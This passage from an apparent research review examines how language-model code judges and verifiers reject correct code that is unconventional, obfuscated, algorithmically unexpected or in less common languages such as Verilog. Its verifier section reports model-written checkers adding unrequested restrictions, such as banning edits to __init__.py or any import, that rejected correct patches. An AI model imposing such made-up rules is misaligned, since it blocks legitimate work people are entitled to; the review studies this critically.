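Crupi and colleagues also concluded that judges systematically underestimate human-written code. They suggest that such code may seem less natural to a language model than model-written code, which would make it unconventional to the judge. The claim was still being cited in November 2026, in Farrag's review of earlier work.

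The evidence is a bias score, which is the share of programs the judge accepts minus the share that pass their tests. On Java, GPT-4's bias score was −0.47 for human-written functions and between +0.19 and +0.41 for functions by each of the eight models. This looks like a strong preference for machine-written code.

However, the human-written functions could not have scored above zero. They were the benchmark's reference solutions, and the researchers had excluded every task whose reference solution failed the tests, so all the remaining functions were correct. A perfect judge would score 0 on such a set, and any mistake would lower the score. The score of −0.47 means that GPT-4 rejected 47% of these functions.

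The machine-written functions included many that failed, and each one that the judge accepted pushed the score up. GPT-4 accepted half of the failing Java functions and rejected 28% of the passing ones. Suppose that it made errors at exactly these rates whoever had written the code, and that 30% of a model's functions passed. The score for that model would be

0.70 × 0.50 − 0.30 × 0.28 = +0.27,

while a set in which every function passed would score −0.28. An impartial judge can therefore produce the change of sign that seemed to reveal a bias.

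A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4 rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all passing Java functions. The second figure includes the human-written functions, so the rate for machine-written ones must be lower. The published scores and error rates imply that it is roughly 19%. The flaw in the bias score doesn't explain this large gap.

The difficulty of the tasks might. Every task has a human-written solution, however hard it is, but a machine-written function counts as correct only if some model managed to solve the task. Easy tasks can contribute up to eight correct machine-written functions each, and the hardest contribute none. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct functions for easy tasks and 60% for hard ones, with no regard to authorship. If half of the human-written functions and a tenth of the machine-written ones are for hard tasks,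 it will reject 35% of the former and 15% of the latter. (These numbers are invented.)

Another complication is that a developer's function in a real project may call others that the judge cannot see. When Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis on self-contained functions, their conclusions about how well the models judged did not change, but this does not settle whether the gap between human and machine code remained. Settling that would require comparing human-written and machine-written solutions to the same tasks. GPT-4 rejected a great many correct human-written functions, but it is not clear from the data so far that it did so because people wrote them.

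### What newer studies of style add

Research from 2026 confirms that coding style still influences language models, but most of it does not measure correctness verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 where a human gave 2. Unconventional code presumably misses out on this extra credit. However, the reported errors are cases where judges were too lenient towards tidy code, and a judge can give untidy code a low quality score without deciding that it fails to work.

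Faros AI's *The effort halo*, the company's account of its own evaluations, reports that each coding model's code has recognisable structural habits that raise or lower a judge's scores by a stable amount. Adding comments, persuasive language, logging or error handling did not increase the scores, and extra scaffolding sometimes reduced them. This is hard to reconcile with Moon and colleagues' finding that a comment reading "correct code" made every judge more lenient. The judges may have improved, or a graded score may respond differently from a yes-or-no verdict.

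The most direct evidence of a preference for conventional code concerns speed. *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* presents ten models with 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets, in which the idiomatic version is at least 5% slower, and asks which snippet in each pair is faster. The best model was right 79.3% of the time, while a simple statistical classifier using only 16 syntactic features reached 92.4%. Each model was confidently wrong about at least one family of idioms, but the families differed from model to model, so there may be no single unconventional style that all judges mark down.

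The benchmark is one-sided in the same way as Crupi and colleagues' human-written set. The idiomatic version is slower in every pair, so a model that always chose the unidiomatic one would get a perfect score. A model could also fail the test by relying on a general belief that idiomatic Python is fast, even if that belief is sensible.

*The Stylistic Blind Spot* reports that rewriting existing benchmarks in a range of coding styles changed models' measured performance by between a 14.92% drop and a 7.51% rise, enough to alter their ranking. Those models were performing coding tasks, not acting as judges. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept the code fixed and varied the prompt. When a GPT-based judge had to pick the better of two sets of unit tests, distracting material in the prompt cut its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. A difference in verdicts between two styles of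 code therefore means little unless the prompt stays exactly the same.

The kind of code also matters. Moon and colleagues used contest submissions, but *Themis* (2026) reports that most reward models, which score code for use in training, do considerably worse on code from real project changes than on contest code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on realistic programming sessions, and the best predicted developers' preferences only 6–18% better than chance. This result suggests that judges may rate code differently from the people who use it, though it measures preference rather than correctness.

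### Can models follow obfuscated code?

Renaming variables and inserting useless code are both standard obfuscation techniques, so Moon and colleagues measured verdicts on mildly obfuscated programs. Nobody appears to have measured verdicts on more heavily obfuscated or deliberately terse code. Most experiments on such code ask a model to predict a program's output for a given input. This is relevant because a judge that cannot work out what a function returns cannot properly check it. But a wrong prediction doesn't show whether the same model would have accepted or rejected the function as a judge.

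One of the heavier techniques is control-flow flattening. It cuts a program into numbered steps and runs them from a single loop, so that the order of the text no longer reveals the order of execution. Applied to the halving version of the power-of-two function, it might give:

```python
def is_power_of_two(n):
    s = 0 if n > 0 else 2
    while s < 2:
        if s == 0:
            s = 1 if n % 2 == 0 else 2
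        elif s == 1:
            n //= 2
            s = 0
    return n == 1
```

The variable `s` holds the number of the next step. Step 0 checks whether n is even, step 1 halves it, and 2 means stop. The function is still correct for every integer.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small models 20 short Python and JavaScript functions in five versions and compared their predictions with those of 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The shares of correct predictions included:

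| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |

Meaningless names did little harm to these three models, and Llama did better with them. Misleading names lowered the scores of the two stronger models by more than ten points each. Moon and colleagues found the same contrast in judges' verdicts, where random names did not increase false rejection overall but misleading comments did. This contrast may extend to much stronger models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated programs.

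Familiar names can also cause a model to make mistakes. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs of benchmark programs and found that models, including GPT-4o, sometimes gave the answer for the original input. Obfuscating the names made this error much rarer, which suggests that the original names had prompted the models to recall an answer instead of working it out. Removing such cues could help a capable model by forcing it to trace the code.

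More often, obfuscation lowers accuracy. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, came closest to asking models for a verdict. They showed four open models a Java program and a statement about its output, such as that a certain call returns 3, and asked whether the statement was true. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points when they obfuscated the program by renaming, inserting dead code, flattening or rerouting calls. Qwen2.5-14B went from 94.6% to 85.3% on one of the two benchmarks. The reported accuracy combines true and false statements, so we can't tell whether obfuscation made the models say "false" too often, which would be the counterpart of false rejection.

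Stronger models may lose much less. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate obfuscated programs into Python and tested the translations. GPT-4.1's success rate was 92.9% on the original programs and 90.0% on the obfuscated ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rate rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. The obfuscation was fairly light, and mostly involved renaming, adding unreachable code, and removing comments and spacing. A model can also translate a program line by line without deciding whether it meets a requirement, so a model that translates obfuscated code well could still judge it poorly.

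### Terse code and the missing measurement

The most relevant research on terse code concerns "atoms of confusion", small patterns known to make programmers misread code. They include the comma operator, omitted braces and an increment in the middle of an expression. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports that these patterns consistently raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text. A pilot study suggests, however, that higher perplexity often doesn't lead to errors.

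Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, asked GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 to predict the output of C++ code with and without each pattern. The comma operator, increments and expressions that depend on operator precedence caused no measurable drop in accuracy. Numbers in an unusual notation caused the largest drop. In C++, a leading zero marks a number as octal, so `013` means 11. GPT-5.3 predicted all five outputs correctly when the numbers were in ordinary notation, but only two when they were not. With five samples per pattern, a single mistake changes the score by 20 points, so only the largest differences deserve any weight.

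GPT-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also had to explain such code in words. Nearly all their descriptions were accurate for every pattern except octal numbers, where 90% were accurate. A judge can evidently describe a terse program well and still be wrong about what it returns.

Equivalence tests, in which a model decides whether two programs always behave the same, are the closest available to a direct test of how models judge dense code. *EquiBench* (2025) includes pairs of programs in x86-64 assembly language, where one program was produced by an automatic search for the best possible sequence of instructions. It also includes heavily optimised programs in CUDA, a language for graphics processors. In both categories, models were good at recognising programs that behaved differently, but often called equivalent programs different. *EquiBench* attributes this to extensive restructuring, which makes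 the two programs look unalike.

This resembles false rejection of unconventional code, except that the model compares the code with a plain program instead of a written requirement. Models also made the opposite error. After the researchers planted synchronisation bugs in a CUDA program, o3-mini declared two of the faulty versions equivalent to the original.

These results and the random-name experiment suggest that judges respond in opposite ways to code they cannot follow. In the equivalence tests, models tended to answer "different", which corresponds to a rejection, while with random names, most judges leaned towards "correct". The difference between the tasks may explain this. Two programs that look unalike give a judge some reason to think they behave differently, whereas a judge with only one program has to find a fault in it, and may accept it if it finds none. If so, a judge might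 falsely reject obfuscated code less often when it checks the code against only the requirement than when it compares the code with a conventional solution.

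## Are correct solutions rejected for using an unexpected algorithm?

Renaming variables or flattening a loop doesn't change a program's method, but a different algorithm requires the judge to follow different reasoning about why the program works. No published study appears to isolate how this affects correctness verdicts. Such a study would need several correct solutions to each task that differ only in algorithm, and a judge that sees them one at a time. In the closest experiments, models judge whether two independently written correct programs are equivalent. In the largest of these, OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly judged 16% to 20% of the pairs not equivalent, and some other models did much worse.

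### A formula in place of a simulation

Suppose n people, numbered from 1, stand in a circle. Starting with person 1, someone spares one person, removes the next, and continues round the circle until one person is left. The task is to return that person's number. The usual solution acts out the process:

```python
from collections import deque

def survivor(n):
    circle = deque(range(1, n + 1))
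    while len(circle) > 1:
        circle.rotate(-1)    # spare one person
        circle.popleft()     # remove the next
    return circle[0]
```

For n = 5 it removes 2, 4, 1 and 5, and returns 3. A single formula gives the same answer:

```python
def survivor(n):
    return 2 * (n - 2 ** (n.bit_length() - 1)) + 1
```

The inner power is the largest power of two that is no bigger than n. For n = 5 it is 4, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

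This works because person 1 always survives when n is a power of two. Each trip round the circle removes exactly half the people and brings the count back to person 1, leaving a smaller power of two. Any other n is a power of two plus some remainder r. After r removals, a power of two remains and the next person to be spared is number 2r + 1, who is now in person 1's position and so survives.

None of this reasoning appears in the code. A judge that compares the formula with the simulation line by line will find that the formula has no circle, loop, removals, or step that carries the count from the last person back to the first. It could correctly list all of these as missing, but the two functions return the same result for every positive n.

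The judge can't trust short formulas either, since one that used `math.log2(n)` here would fail on some large numbers, as the logarithm test for powers of two does. To reach a sound verdict, the judge has to work out the argument or already know it. Many models probably know this one, since the puzzle is the classic Josephus problem. A fair experiment would need less well-known formulas.

### Comparing two correct programs

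Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used 500 programming-contest problems. For each problem they drew at random two human-written solutions that passed all the tests and one that failed, in each of C++, Java and Python. They then showed models the problem and two programs, and asked whether the programs were functionally equivalent. For pairs in the same language, the ranges across the three languages were:

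| Model | Two correct programs: said "equivalent" | One correct, one wrong: said "different" |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 83–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 91–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 65–71% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 2–3% |

GPT-OSS-20B leaned heavily towards "different", while Mistral called nearly everything equivalent. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model.

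Two solutions drawn at random may well use the same algorithm, so these figures show the effect of independent authorship, which includes more than the choice of algorithm. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was slightly more likely to label two programs "equivalent" when they shared more of their wording and structure, even after adjusting for the true answer, the difficulty of the problem, the language and the length. This suggests a penalty for unexpected algorithms, which usually produce less similar code, but rearranging the same algorithm also makes two programs look less alike.

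Problem difficulty had a larger effect. On the easiest problems, o4-mini recognised 83.0% of correct pairs as equivalent and wrongly called 5.5% of mismatched pairs equivalent. On the hardest problems, those shares were 54.2% and 33.3%. The effect of difficulty could therefore be mistaken for bias against unusual algorithms, as it could in the comparison of human-written and machine-written code.

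Some of the errors look like the Josephus case. In one pair of programs, both count pairs of items by moving pointers along a list, but one moves them left and the other moves them right. The model misinterpreted the ordering property that the counting relies on, so it treated the difference in direction as evidence that the programs behave differently.

Sun and colleagues examined 72 of the cases counted as persistent failures for o4-mini and decided that the model had been right in 17. In 13 of those, the problem allowed more than one correct output. For example, if a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, then for 1, 9, 4, 6 one program may return 1 and 9 and another 4 and 6. Both programs are correct, but they are not equivalent. A judge that treats any difference from the reference as an error would make a false rejection here, even if it traced both programs perfectly.

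In *EquiBench*, which tested older models, average accuracy was 67.3% on independently written Python solutions, described as algorithmically different, and 76.4% on solutions that differ only in variable names. Both figures combine equivalent and inequivalent pairs, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from models wrongly answering "different".

For assembly language, the benchmark does report the two errors separately. o3-mini recognised 99.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 69.5% of the equivalent ones. In one equivalent pair, both programs count the 1s in a number's binary form. One loops over the bits. The other, like the Josephus formula, has no loop, because it uses `popcnt`, a processor instruction that does the whole count.

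### Does a reference solution anchor the judge?

A judge that receives the simulation as a reference might treat it as the definition of correctness. Older automatic metrics do so by design. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, notes that metrics based on matching words often penalise correct translations whose syntax differs from the reference. A language model can accept different wording but may still require the same steps. The risk exists even when nobody supplies a reference, since some judges write their own first, as in Jiang and colleagues' study.

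The closest test of anchoring found none. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two models whether the tests for a software task would reject some correct fixes. Adding the official fix to the prompt changed the models' combined verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, while repeating the original prompt changed it on 6. However, the prompt told the models to picture competent developers who each write their own correct fix without having seen the official one. An anchored judge fails to consider such independent fixes, and an ordinary judge's prompt doesn't include a reminder to do so.

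A better test would compare false rejection rates with and without a reference solution, separately for solutions that follow its algorithm and solutions that don't. The solutions could be sorted the way *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) sorts written explanations of algorithms for contest problems, where annotators mark each correct explanation as the same as the official approach or different from it.

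### Graders of student programs

Research on model graders has not measured how they treat correct solutions that use an unexpected algorithm, though automatic grading should be a good source of evidence because students often solve exercises in ways the teacher didn't anticipate. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) reports that models differ systematically in the grades they give to programming work, but it does not separate expected from unexpected approaches.

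Many grades mix correctness with other qualities. *StepGrade* (2025) has a model assess functionality, code quality and algorithmic efficiency, so a correct but slow program could lose marks without being falsely rejected. The judge prompt in *Coding Triangle* (2025) tells the model to award a single point only if the logic is correct and the time complexity is acceptable, so a zero may mean that the program is wrong or only that it is slow.

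### When a model writes the checker

Running a program avoids the need to follow its reasoning, but somebody still has to decide what to check. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers, programs that accept or reject proposed solutions to a task. Each model had only the instructions and working environment that a solver would have. The 222 tasks included 47 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest involved calling tools or operating simulated services such as a bank or a shop. The researchers then ran each verifier on correct and incorrect solutions that the model that wrote it had not seen.

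On the bug fixes, the verifiers accepted an average of 40.2% of the correct patches and rejected 90.6% of the wrong ones. Kimi K3's verifiers did best, accepting 79.5% of the correct patches and rejecting 97.5% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.1's verifiers accepted no correct patches. Some verifiers crashed or ran out of time, but over the full set of tasks, explicit rejection was the main reason every model's verifiers failed to accept correct solutions.

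The correct solutions were of three kinds: the reference, cosmetic variants, and alternatives that used a different implementation or sequence of actions. The published counts for all 222 tasks give these acceptance rates:

| Author of the verifiers | Reference | Cosmetic variants | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
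| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.2% | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| All 19 models | 53.8% | 54.6% | 49.5% |

Verifiers accepted alternative solutions about four points less often than reference solutions overall, and 13 points less often with GPT-6 Astra. These gaps are rough, because the three kinds of solution come from different mixtures of tasks. A much bigger problem is that the verifiers failed to accept nearly half of the reference solutions. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. Such a verifier has no particular bias against unexpected solutions, since it also rejects the expected one.

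Verifiers can reject correct solutions because of arbitrary restrictions on the form of the code. For one bug in Django, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The same rule covered test configuration files, so it was probably meant to stop patches from tampering with the tests. But Django keeps ordinary source code in one of its `__init__.py` files, and the official fix changes that code. The verifier therefore rejected all four correct patches (the official fix and cosmetic variants of it) without running them. Three other verifiers that the same model wrote for this bug accepted all four and still rejected all ten wrong patches, so the ban was not needed to catch the wrong ones.

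The model had tested its verifier before submitting it, but its sample of a correct patch happened to change a different file, so the test passed without revealing the ban. More samples of the same kind would not have revealed it either.

Another verifier rejected any solution that contained an import, a class definition or a `with` statement. The reference solution imports two modules, so the verifier rejected it without evaluating it. Yin and colleagues don't count this as a clear mistake, because the instructions didn't fully specify the form of the code. They selected such cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each type of restriction is.

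### Tests that require one implementation

Human-written tests can be just as narrow. The tests in SWE-bench come from the change that originally fixed each bug and were written to confirm that fix, not to accept every correct one. Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge, from each task's description and tests, whether some reasonable correct fix would fail. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in the related SWE-bench Pro (35%). On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly narrow tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks with sound tests.

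In one flagged task, a date field in Django crashes when a user enters an enormous number. The tests require the repaired code to return the text `0-0-0`, which the bug report never mentions. A fix that returns the user's own input, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another case, in which the tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the task description doesn't mention. A solution without that function fails however well it works.

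To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests it had flagged as too narrow, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches pass whether or not the original tests were too narrow, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. For those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. The researchers inspected some of these and found that many fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct all along.

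Most of these narrow tests require a particular error message, return value or name, not a particular algorithm. The exceptions are mostly among the 39 tasks in Verified and 115 in Pro with the most severe rating, which covers tests that depend on how the fix was written, for instance by examining internal state. The Josephus formula would pass any test of its inputs and outputs, but would fail a test that checked the contents of `circle` after each removal.

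A test that checks only outputs can still penalise an unexpected algorithm if it requires an exact match. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6, so a program that adds numbers in an unusual order may differ from the reference in the last digit. A program that works on several parts of a problem at once may print its lines in a different order. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of code performance, allows for both differences.

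Adding tests to catch hidden faults can cause more correct solutions to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of SWE-ABS, a project that strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified, found that some of their added tests were tied to the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found signs of the same trade-off when they used model-written tests to select training data. Keeping solutions that failed a few tests, or letting a model judge them, improved the trained model by two to four points, although allowing some failures helped only when the tests were demanding. The gain suggests that strict tests had discarded useful solutions, but doesn't prove that those solutions were correct.

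Narrow tests also distort measurements of judges. When the tests fail a correct but unexpected patch, a judge that rejects it gets credit for catching a bug. Shen and colleagues found signs of this problem when they rechecked their labels, and it may also explain part of the high false acceptance that Li found, especially on patches by stronger agents. Aggarwal and Hu counted failed patches in the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found 2,434 on the flagged tasks, but only 812 on the much larger group that neither model flagged.

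## Do judges reject more correct code in less common languages?

No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving judges the same tasks solved in a common language and in a rare one. The most detailed evidence concerns Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Mahmud found that judges rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of correct Verilog modules, depending on the judge. The only one of these judges that Farrag also tested, using Python and Java, had a lower false rejection rate in Verilog.

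### Twelve judges of Verilog

Verilog differs from Python in more than syntax. A module describes parts of a circuit that all work at once, and many of them change only when a clock signal ticks. Every value has a fixed number of bits. A judge has to work out when each value changes and how many bits it has.

Mahmud collected 114 specifications, each with one correct and one buggy module. The correct modules are reference solutions from existing benchmarks. Ninety-seven of the buggy modules are failed attempts by language models, and engineers planted faults in the other 17. Mahmud ran all the modules in a simulator and kept a pair only if the correct module passed the benchmark's tests and the buggy one failed them. The judges saw the specification and one module at a time, without comments that might give away the answer.

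| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
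| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Eleven of the twelve judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so they differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. Together, the twelve made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

All the correct modules are ordinary Verilog, so the study covers an uncommon language but not unusual style within it. It also has no matching set of Python programs, so GPT-4.1's 58.8% could reflect trouble with Verilog or a tendency to reject code in any language.

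Familiarity may still have affected the results. The judges did better on the 97 tasks from an established benchmark, whose solutions may have been in their training data, than on the 17 from a newer one. But the newer designs are also longer and more complicated, so they may be harder to judge.

### How reliable are the labels?

Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six after finding that the supposedly buggy module had no logical fault. Three of these modules have a delay written into the code, which a simulator applies but the tools that turn Verilog into a circuit ignore. Their logic matched the reference's, but their output changed too late for the tests. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles the start of a run.

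The judges had accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and under the original labels each acceptance counted as a missed bug. Removing the six pairs halved false acceptances, from 118 to 59. Claude Haiku 5.5's false acceptance rate fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. The audit barely affected false rejection, because the mislabelled modules had all been labelled buggy.

At least one of the modules labelled correct may also be mislabelled. All twelve judges rejected the same reference module, and Mahmud found that it doesn't match its specification for one combination of inputs. Haiku rejected only two modules labelled correct, including this one. If that rejection was justified, Haiku's false rejection rate drops to one in 113, or 0.9%, while GPT-4.1's hardly changes.

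Other reference modules could have faults that their tests miss. Mahmud notes that a formal equivalence check, which compares a module with the reference on every possible input, would cover cases that the tests do not. But it would not reveal a mistake in the reference itself.

### A rule applied in the wrong place

One false rejection shows how a judge can know a rule of Verilog and still misapply it. The module multiplies two four-bit numbers, `mul_a` and `mul_b`, by adding shifted copies of the first. This line makes the copies:

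```verilog
assign temp[i] = mul_b[i] ? mul_a << i : 'd0;
```

The line shifts `mul_a` left by i places if bit i of `mul_b` is 1, and gives 0 otherwise. Each `temp[i]` has eight bits. For 15 × 8, `mul_a` is 1111 and only bit 3 of `mul_b` is 1, so the shifted copy should be 01111000, which is 120.

Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with a stated confidence of 0.98 because it mistakenly treated the shift as keeping only four bits, which would leave binary 1000, or 8, and make the multiplication wrong. In an assignment like this one, Verilog widens `mul_a` to the eight bits of the destination before shifting it, so no bits are lost.

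The judge used a real Verilog rule where it doesn't apply. The shift would keep only four bits if it were inside braces, which Verilog uses to join groups of bits. The mistake resembles applying C's precedence rule to the Python power-of-two function, but here both rules belong to Verilog.

### The same judge in a second Verilog study

Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, tested four older judges on a different set of Verilog tasks. Four models each wrote five designs for each of 78 specifications, and the same four models then judged the designs. Between 56% and 60% of each model's designs passed the benchmark's tests. The judges accepted these shares of the correct designs:

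| Judge | Written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written by gpt-oss-120b | Written by Qwen 3 Coder | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.8% | 68.3% | 78.3% | 49.5% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2% | 63.4% | 75.1% | 39.9% | 60.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.6% | 18.8% | 18.0% | 7.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 5.2% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The remaining designs were not all false rejections. Alvanaki and colleagues report that the stricter judges often abstained.

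One judge, gpt-oss-120b, was tested in both Verilog studies. It rejected 14.9% of Mahmud's correct modules but failed to accept 39.5% of the correct designs here. Its false acceptance rate was also higher here, at 20.2% compared with 1.8%. The language was the same, so the differences must come from the tasks, the designs or how the researchers asked for a verdict. A similar gap between a Python study and a Verilog study would therefore be weak evidence that the language caused it.

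The results also depend on which model wrote the code. All four judges, including Qwen 3 Coder itself, were least likely to accept correct designs written by Qwen 3 Coder. Each judge's acceptance rate for wrong designs was also lowest, or tied for lowest, when Qwen had written them, so the judges seem to have rejected Qwen's code more readily whether or not it worked.

This result is more relevant to unconventional code than Mahmud's results are, because it compares programs within one language. The way Qwen writes Verilog may make judges more likely to reject its correct designs. But the four models did not necessarily solve the same tasks, so Qwen's correct designs may have been harder to judge. The study also doesn't measure how Qwen's style differs from the other models'.

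### Is Verilog judged more harshly than Python?

Claude Haiku 5.5 is the only judge that Mahmud and Farrag both used. It rejected 1.8% of the correct Verilog modules, compared with 10.8% of the audited Python and Java programs with the verdict-only prompt and 18.6% with the explain-and-fix prompt. A penalty for less common languages would produce the opposite pattern.

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and some of Haiku's rejections in Farrag's study may have been justified. Even so, Haiku's results show that a judge can be reliable on short Verilog modules.

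Older judges rejected a lot of correct code in both languages. Mahmud's twelve judges rejected 24% of the correct modules on average. Jin and Chen's five judges rejected an average of 41.9% of Python programs with the verdict-only prompt, although some of those programs were faulty. The two averages come from different models, and switching judges changes the rejection rate by far more than the difference between the averages.

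### Comparisons among common languages

Judges show no consistent preference among widely used languages. Moon and colleagues gave judges correct contest programs in several languages before making any changes to them. The false rejection rates were:

| Judge | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 15.3% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.0% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.2% |
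| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.8% | 35.8% | 38.3% | 32.8% |

Each of the three judges was most lenient in a different language, and none in Python. No judge's rates varied by more than six points between languages, while the judges differed from one another by at least 16 points in JavaScript and more in the other languages. The contest problems may not have been the same in every language, so the small differences between languages could come from the choice of problems.

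Comparisons of Python with Java have given conflicting results about which language judges treat more harshly. Farrag's judges rejected more Java than Python on the same tasks, though partly because they noticed real faults in the translations. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of correct Java functions and 54% of correct Python functions, but the tasks differed between the two languages.

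Reward models also work about equally well across common languages. *CodeScaler* (2026) tested one on the same tasks in five languages. A language model wrote eight solutions to each task, and the reward model picked one. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the success rate by 4.1 points in Python, 5.2 in C++, 8.0 in Java, 3.6 in Go and 1.2 in JavaScript.

A reward model can judge code less accurately in languages left out of its training. *Themis* trained one version of a reward model on 50,000 pairs of Python programs and another on 50,000 pairs from eight languages. The Python-only version picked the better of two programs 86% of the time in Python, but only 70% to 72% of the time in C, C# and C++. The multi-language version scored between 83% and 88% in every language. Since the model had to prefer one program in each pair, these results suggest weaker knowledge of the missing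 languages rather than false rejection.

### Weak knowledge or suspicion?

A judge could reject more correct code in a less common language for two reasons. It may have learned the language poorly and misread what the code does, in which case it should also accept more incorrect code. Or it may require stronger evidence before accepting unfamiliar code, in which case it should accept less incorrect code. Comparing false acceptance rates across languages therefore helps to distinguish the two explanations.

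In Mahmud's results, Llama 3.3 70B fits the first description. It rejected 41% of the correct modules and accepted 26% of the buggy ones. GPT-4.1 looks more like the second, since it rejected 59% of the correct modules and accepted only two of the 114 buggy ones.

A judge that rejects most code will reject most buggy code even if it can't identify the bugs, so Mahmud also checked the judges' reasons for rejecting buggy modules. Other language models compared each explanation with the actual fault, and a person reviewed every explanation that those models flagged as a false claim. GPT-4.1 named the real fault in 103 of the 114 buggy modules and Llama in only 47, so GPT-4.1 was evidently good enough at Verilog to find most of the bugs.

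GPT-4.1's high false rejection rate must therefore have some other cause as well. When Mahmud asked it to reason before giving a verdict, the rate fell to 19.3%, although the new prompt added no information about Verilog. The standard prompt may also have raised the rate by telling judges not to assume that code with valid syntax works correctly. GPT-4.1 might be just as strict about Python under the same prompt, so these results don't show a bias against Verilog in particular.

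The two explanations can also combine in a single verdict. One buggy module resets itself at the wrong time. It also uses a construct that older versions of Verilog forbid but its successor, SystemVerilog, allows. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of the construct and never mentioned the reset. Mahmud counted these verdicts as correct, but the same objection would have led to a false rejection if the reset had worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly treated the construct as legal but missed the reset bug and wrongly accepted the module.

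Judges that perform poorly in a language could abstain. Mahmud's prompt allowed this when they lacked evidence, but the published counts imply that none of the more than 2,700 verdicts was an abstention. Some of the judges in Alvanaki and colleagues' study did abstain, which kept their false acceptance low but left most correct designs without approval. If abstentions count as rejections, the results can't distinguish a judge that abstains on correct code from one that judges it incorrect.

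### COBOL, an old language with little public code

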